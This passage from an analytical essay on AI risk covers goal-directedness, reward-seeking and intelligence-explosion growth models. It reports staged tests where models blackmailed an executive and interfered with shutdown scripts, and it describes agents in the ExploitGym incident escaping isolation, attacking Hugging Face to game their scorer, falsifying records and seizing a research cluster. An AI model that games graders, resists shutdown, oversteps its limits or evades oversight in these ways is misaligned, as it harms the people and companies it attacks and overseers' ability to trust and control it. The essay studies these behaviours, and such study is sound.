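In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that real systems will be so consistent. She argues that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of machines, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also works the windows intelligently, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by seizing every well-priced opportunity, including upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Only the last kind is a maximiser, and no physical system can fully be one, because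 working out the best possible action every time takes more computation than anything could perform. Grace calls everything short of a maximiser a pseudo-agent, including people.

She thinks many useful machines could be even less consistent than people. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough well-chosen reflexes, it would reliably tidy the house. It wouldn't discover strange new ways to make the house tidy, and unless one of its reflexes happened to change its own thinking, nothing would push it to become more consistent.

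Grace then examines the forces that might push AI towards maximising, one of which is commercial. Customers want to hand over an objective and leave the strategy to the machine, which favours systems with goals. But if maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, customers also have a reason to choose less goal-directed systems, because the trait that could lead to catastrophe would first cause many smaller unwelcome surprises. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

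Another possible force is an agent's own interest in consistency. An agent whose preferences conflict does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that it may do this badly. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular. She concedes that repairs like this are probably rarer than ones that help. More importantly, she argues that all these forces have some finite strength, which nobody had measured, and that nobody knew how much consistency a disaster would require.

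A natural reply is that competition and longer tasks strengthen those forces. No list of reflexes covers everything that can go wrong in a week-long software project, so an agent has to keep track of its goal and find new ways to reach it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the ability to work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks. A developer whose agents give up early will lose customers to one whose agents carry on. Competition could also weaken the restraint that Grace expects from buyers. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a developer whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models can use such a model anyway, train against the warning signs and risk teaching the model to hide them, or fall behind its rivals.

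This reply is convincing about the direction of change, but it doesn't show that the change ends in a maximiser. An agent could work relentlessly on each job and have no goal once the job was over. The distinction matters less as jobs get longer. An agent whose job was to run a company indefinitely would have no natural stopping point.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

If longer tasks made models more consistent, their mistakes on long tasks should all point the same way. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting errors into two parts,

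error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If the right answer to a question is 100, a model that always says 110 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that says 90 and 110 equally often has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A maximiser with the wrong goal should resemble the first model, since it would go wrong in the same direction every time.

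Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more erratic. When asked an open question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

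Making models larger had mixed effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors became more erratic, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

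Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence against a maximiser for the models and tasks they tested, but weaker evidence about future models. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while both systematic and random error shrink, and a model that rarely strays from its aim can still do harm even if its few lapses are random. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, which for o4-mini fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. Much software work can be repeated in this way, although Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world often can't.

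The most serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the reward in their tasks matched what people wanted. Where the two differ, they worry that the gap will come to account for most of the error as more capable models get better at pursuing whatever the reward measures. Their experiments therefore count against the idea that long tasks by themselves turn a model into a maximiser, but do not address reward hacking.

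### Drifting into one quantity

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) found behaviour that looks much more like the paperclip story. It tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games of 100 steps each, with ten runs of each game per model. In one game, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Another had two such quantities. In a third, the model allocated up to ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance between them. In the last, it harvested a resource that regrows. The models saw all their past actions and a separate score for each objective.

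Both models largely succeeded with a single quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25. With a few interruptions, it kept raising the amount, and by the 99th step it was adding 325. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that such failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers". They do, but the scores suggest a different cause. The model earned one point for each unit it added. If the quantity missed its target by more than a small margin, the model lost ten points for each unit of the miss. On the 99th step it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000, whereas an agent maximising its score would have stopped adding units long before.

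The game with two stocks went wrong in the same way. In one run, despite an explicit hint about balance that had improved performance overall, GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and gave everything to the second stock for the rest of the game. By the last step it was earning less than one point from the harvest and losing 489 for the imbalance.

Both runs look like a model continuing a number pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this as one possible explanation, describing it as a drift towards imitating one's own recent actions. They also suggest that training may have taught models to add up separate rewards, which can make pursuing one and neglecting the rest seem best, or that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates,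 identified the patterns by reading the logs, and used two models from 2024 that were small for their time. The results show that a system can look like a maximiser without maximising anything. Such behaviour could still do harm if the quantity were real, but an error of this kind gives a model no reason to resist correction.

Other agents have failed to defend their goals. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that were told to minimise emissions and then pressured to maximise profit instead. Emails from invented stakeholders worked best when they appealed to the agents' training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Blunt demands worked less well. Agents also found it harder to stick to their objective when the task required them to adapt. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, these agents could be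 argued out of their goal, which makes them easier to correct but also easier to misuse.

### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues looked more directly at whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its grader rewards, even when the user or the developer wants something else. They call this reward-seeking.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles and textbooks. Telling it what the grader likes would not be a reliable test, because models don't always treat what a prompt says as true. One copy of the model learned that graders reward a certain style of computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points, which means the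 model is following the grader's preference over its developer's.

The researchers measured this gap at several stages in the training of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. It tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set other authorities, such as the user and the developer, against each other. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. Its beliefs about the grader made little difference to whether it kept the promise early in training, but a large difference later.

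The method also gave the expected result on a model known to cheat. Researchers at Redwood Research had separately trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tasks, and this version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model with a weaker habit of cheating. In another example, a late-stage model was asked for a random odd number. The request came with stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

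This is the best evidence that current training gives models a goal, and that the goal is to score well. The measurements come from one training run without the safety training that released models receive, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in those models. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow because every leading laboratory is increasing its use of reinforcement learning. Their definition leaves open whether a model pursues the score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

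A model that seeks only a good score differs from a paperclip maximiser mainly in how far ahead it looks. *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share one reward. If an episode lasts an hour, an AI could not realistically raise its score by taking over the world. If the AI treats months of work as one episode, seizing control of whatever decides the score becomes more plausible. Horizon length mattered in the same way in the off-switch calculation. The essay adds that developers would probably notice score-seeking models early, because such models have little reason to hide a successful cheat once they have received the reward. Training against the visible cases might then leave models that aim to survive the selection process itself, which would be harder to detect.

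### Staged tests and real workplaces

The most publicised evidence of power-seeking comes from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many of them resorted to blackmail. Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems. Critics objected that the settings were contrived, with a convenient threat and few other ways out. The tests show that models can behave this way, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, or of whether the models were protecting themselves, finishing a task or playing a part that the story suggested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of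 alignment evaluations, so good behaviour in a staged test is also hard to interpret.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, put little weight on such demonstrations in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. Its evidence about motives included incidents that companies had disclosed publicly or reported to METR in confidence, cheating by models in METR's own evaluations, and the incentives that training creates.

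According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were considerably weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

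The motive METR described was narrower than a desire for independence. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This was the broadest examination of real conduct by anyone outside the companies, and it found many signs that agents were trying to score well but no maximiser. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a capable schemer would try to avoid detection. But METR judged the agents poor at stealth, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a long campaign.

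### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case came two months after METR's report, when OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure the abilities of several models. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

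Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack grew out of a shared project to deceive the program that scored the agents' exercises. The agents already had a way to produce the answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Accounts of their motives differ in emphasis, but in all of them most of the agents were trying to pass a test. Their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Greenblatt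 (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, lists that search as a secondary reason, along with obtaining credentials and shared computing resources.

The agents were also wrong about the test. The scorer OpenAI used did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the answers they already had would have passed. OpenAI concludes that the attack did not improve their scores.

This error differed from the kind that Hägele and colleagues measured. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began to spread, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, whereas random mistakes would have led them to do different things. The agents were influencing one another, so they do not count as hundreds of independent cases. Still, they pursued a mistaken plan consistently and with great skill. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were also more likely to join the message board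 the longer they were allowed to work. Here, longer effort made the departures from instructions more systematic, in a setting where the agents' aim had diverged from their developers' aim.

Some of the behaviour matches Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. OpenAI found that certain agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Agents divided the labour, and some altered parts of the records of their actions. They wanted to falsify only the records they thought the automatic scorer would read, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

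Other behaviour fits neither a maximiser nor a purely selfish score-seeker. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own result to gain information for the others. The sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. METR found a general inclination to assist "peers", and OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Agents also adopted one another's goals too readily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents obstructed the group by ignoring requests to pause and blocking the work of others.

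The incident is therefore poor evidence for the paperclip scenario's first claim, that an AI pursues one goal without limit. It is fairly strong evidence for part of the second, that ordinary goals can give an AI reason to seize resources. The agents needed no lasting ambition to act as they did. In the off-switch calculation, an AI left the switch alone if it was reluctant enough to override people. In this incident, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unauthorised, but they were not reluctant enough to stop.

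OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. When an agent broke into a hidden part of its environment and copied the correct answer, it received a high reward, which reinforced the cheating. Such cheating became more common during training runs that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. The tasks made the problem worse, because the agents rarely gave up and some tasks may have had no legitimate solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

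METR's conclusions have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that drives its behaviour. Their remit ended on 13 July, so their findings on motive do not cover the next six days, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They also did not assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

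OpenAI later tested how readily its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products instead of the sparse set-up used for research models. A paperclip maximiser would not abandon its goal because its instructions changed, so the result suggests that the models' behaviour depends heavily on the situation. The evidence is limited, however, because a model might also have held back if it could tell that its developers were watching for this behaviour.

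## Under what conditions would AI improve itself at a runaway pace?

The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it becomes far more capable than the people around it, and in most versions of the story it does so by improving itself. The idea of runaway self-improvement predates the paperclip story. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

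Good took that last step for granted. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better at research, but the next improvement takes 20 per cent more research. The successor will take about 9 per cent longer to make its improvement than its designer did. If the pattern continues, progress slows down even though every machine is better than its predecessor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fully automating AI research would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

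### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains how it applies to AI. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. One simple measure is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that *A* rose 700-fold by that measure between 2019 and 2026.

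The speed at which *A* improves, written *Ȧ*, depends on the amount of research labour *L* and on *A* itself (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

*Ȧ* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

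With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* grows by a smaller percentage each year, so a field that wants to keep up its pace has to keep hiring. AI could change this because more efficient AI also means a larger workforce. Once AI systems do all the research, halving the compute that each one needs allows the same chips to run twice as many. Labour then equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives

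*Ȧ* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, the right-hand side is a constant times *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β.

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. When *A* has doubled, it has twice as far to go to double again, but improvements now arrive 2^*r* times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last, which is 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long if *r* is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

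| *r* | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

The gap is modest at first and then becomes enormous. At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Real progress can't be infinite, and Ord is not sure anyone working on the subject believes it will be. Researchers who use the equation expect it to stop fitting before then, but they disagree about how far AI would have advanced when it does.

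### How quickly do ideas run out?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the letter *r* differently. It defines *r* as the returns ratio λ/β, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research on it. The returns ratio and the exponent are both above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but other values differ. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to returns ratios of 0.83 and 1.25, and a returns ratio of 3 corresponds to an exponent of 1.67.

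Progress speeds up as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, even if ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after 8 months.

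Nobody has measured the returns ratio for an AI workforce, so the estimates come from research by humans. Forethought relies mainly on a study of computer vision by the research group Epoch, which estimated research effort from the number of people publishing in the field. The study's central estimate of the ratio was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's own best guess is roughly 1 to 4, which includes informal upward adjustments for things that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities.

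Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill whose central estimates of the ratio are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

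These estimates favour an acceleration, but not by enough to settle the matter. Epoch's range for computer vision extends below 1. Epoch also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. (The two may not differ much. When OpenAI studied image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.)

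The answer also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been rising, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training large models, to 10-fold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about the middle of the estimates for staff numbers at leading laboratories, the returns ratio is 1.0 on the low estimate of efficiency growth and 2.5 on the high one. Counting experimental compute in research effort would change the ratio again. Cunningham and colleagues' own tentative calculation, which draws on reports of how much AI helps engineers, suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

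Progress could be fast at first even with a returns ratio below 1, because full automation would suddenly add a lot of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Forethought supposes that the first software doubling after automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a ratio of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

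All these figures assume a fixed amount of compute. In practice, better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to run more slowly than the software loop, but it could help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

### A loop that turns in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every discovery immediately made the whole AI workforce more productive. But developers have to train a new model before it can help design the next one, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of this process the *generation time*. Accounting for it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

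He proves that, when growth comes in steps, a quantity reaches infinity by some date if and only if it meets two conditions. The generation time, or length of each step, must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those steps must not add up to a finite total. Far exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. For example, steps that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, so even a gain of one unit per step would lead to infinity. Steps of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so no finite gain per step, however large, would lead to infinity by a fixed date.

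The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI takes over the research behind these doublings and the first one takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. After four years they would have completed infinitely many. Ord finds the example instructive but impractical, because faster chips have required more and more labour and capital, and there are limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation.

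Few real loops could keep shortening their generation time like that. If the generation time has any minimum, even a single day, the loop turns only a finite number of times before any given date, and each turn adds a finite amount, so the total never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. A system that squares its score on every turn goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes 4 billion on the fifth turn. In the continuous model, growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date occurs only under very particular assumptions. With a minimum generation time, such growth becomes the default, because it occurs whenever the gain per turn rises more than in proportion to *A*.

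Developers could try to keep shortening the loop. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which could make a training run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model. Eth and Davidson therefore think that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, but he expects every kind of loop to reach a minimum length. One cycle can take decades for a new method of printing chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for rewriting the software around a model. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if everything else stayed the same.

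He thinks an explosion might plausibly go through several phases. At first people do the research and *A* grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off. Before that point, growth could be very fast. If each turn doubles *A* and the generation time falls from a year to a minimum of a month, *A* would go from doubling every year to growing 4,096-fold every year.

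The height of the ceiling therefore matters more than whether the curve would, in theory, become vertical. Ord points out that progress could stall well below the limits of intelligence, for example because of gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the ceiling to be only slightly above human level. The main parameters in Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the returns to research, the initial speed-up from automation, and the distance to the limits of software, which nobody knows.

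Early data would not reveal which course an explosion was taking. According to Ord, if some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. Yet even if that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would still be finite at any given date. A period of accelerating returns is evidence that an explosion is under way but can't confirm it, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change later.

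### What exactly would explode?

In the growth equation, the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Intelligence is harder to model because researchers don't agree on what to measure or which scale to use, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

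A quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together, so switching between them does not affect whether growth becomes infinite. But some other measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 per cent reliability. Ord applies this to METR's widely used "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

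Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. This matters for the paperclip scenario because an AI could rapidly become better at AI research without becoming much better at taking over the world. The researchers think a narrow acceleration might occur in work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, programming and many parts of mathematics. It could eventually spill over into other work, but the growth equation does not imply that it would.

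If AI can improve only some of the algorithms it depends on, its progress might accelerate only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve just one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve, and the spurt would end unless AI started to improve the other process too. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already nearly as good as it can be. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

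### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not justified. He considers the claim extraordinary and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

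One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s each billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the capacity of chips kept doubling about every two years. Thorstad uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who assumed that roughly constant effort could produce such doublings. In the model Bostrom built on that assumption, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is right about the history, which removes the main support for that model.

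However, his chip figures are consistent with the growth equation, which already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the last. An automated loop would fizzle only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last. Forethought similarly reports returns ratios of about 5 to 7 for computer hardware, though these may be somewhat too high. Hardware did not explode, because better chips did not do the research that produced the next ones. Thorstad is right that using AI researchers can't stop ideas from getting harder to find, but an explosion only requires the number of researchers to grow faster than the difficulty.

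Chan and colleagues give the same kind of reply in general terms. They accept that returns diminish but argue that the limited estimates available suggest growth in AI labour would more than compensate.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs to it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in compute produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. His broader point is good, but it is more about what an explosion would produce than whether one could happen. A labour explosion requires only that more AI researchers make more discoveries, so it could produce an enormous number of competent researchers without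 producing a superintelligence.

His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues suggest ways round some of the slow steps, such as improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch. But they describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and have no direct evidence of how much slow processes like training would hold back progress. A bottleneck of this kind could stop the acceleration and still leave AI progressing very fast. Ord observes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

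## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the runaway?

Full automation could give a leading AI developer the equivalent of millions of researchers, but they would all need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute as before. The growth equation leaves out this problem because it treats labour as the only input to research.

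One reply is that clever AI researchers would use the chips better. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the sceptic's answer before disputing it. The sceptic argues that better use of chips helps only up to a point, after which progress depends on how many experiments the developer can run. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last. The sceptic therefore expects progress to slow eventually if the stock of chips is fixed.

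### Can researchers stand in for chips?

The strength of this objection depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, and a developer wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost. If it responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it can hardly change the mix, the elasticity is close to 0. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

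The usual formula for research output *F*, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both inputs are set to 1 today, and labour then rises to 10 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks the 0.05 towards zero but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so output can never exceed 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output. The table gives output relative to today for larger increases in labour, with compute fixed.

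| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, the best case is less than two and a half times the worst, but with a million times the labour, it is more than 100,000 times the worst. A modest speed-up early in automation would therefore be weak evidence of where the process was heading.

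Estimates of this elasticity in other parts of the economy mostly fall between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the speed of AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover roughly twofold variations in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. He finds a cap below 10 times today's speed implausible, given what unlimited brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, and thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

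From this he concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion. This conclusion is stronger for a tenfold increase in labour than for a thousandfold one, where an elasticity of 0.83 gives less than a third of the output that an elasticity of 1 would. His range also comes from reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurement.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

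Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the higher the estimated elasticity.

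Their baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate is −0.10 in another specification, where the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

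The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became cheaper and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as expected if compute could replace labour. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

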